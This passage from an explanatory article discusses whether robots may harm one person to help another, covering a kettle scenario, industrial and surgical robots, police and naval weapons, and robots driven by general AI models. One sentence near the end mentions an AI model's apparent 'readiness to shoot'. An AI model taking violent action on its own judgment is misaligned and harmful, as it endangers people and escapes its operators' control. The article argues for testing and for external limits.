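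For this robot, the best rule is probably to keep the kettle level, move it away from both people if there is room, and call for help. The robot could help the man up once the kettle is down. This rule gives the robot some freedom in how it helps but doesn't let it endanger the child to help the man.

### Whether any robot on sale may harm one person to help another

No manufacturer appears to permit a robot on general sale to injure or seriously endanger one person in order to help another. The industrial limits on robots' force and distance from people contain no exception for rescues. Surgical robots cut people, but for the patient's own benefit and under a surgeon's control. In 2016, police in Dallas used a robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman, but officers steered the robot and made the decision.

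Weapons are the main exception. Navies buy guns such as Phalanx, which can fire automatically at incoming missiles and aircraft to protect a ship's crew. Operators decide when to switch on the automatic mode, and commanders accept the danger to anyone aboard a target.

Robots that run on general AI models are harder to classify, because the lack of explicit permission to intervene doesn't mean they are prohibited from doing so. Google offers its planning model for robots to developers, but only early partners can use its models that control movement directly. The planning model builds on Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), so Gemini 4 Neon's readiness to shoot doesn't show how the planning model would behave. A developer who connects any such model to a strong arm should test what it does when two people need help, and set limits outside the model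 on what the arm can do to either person.
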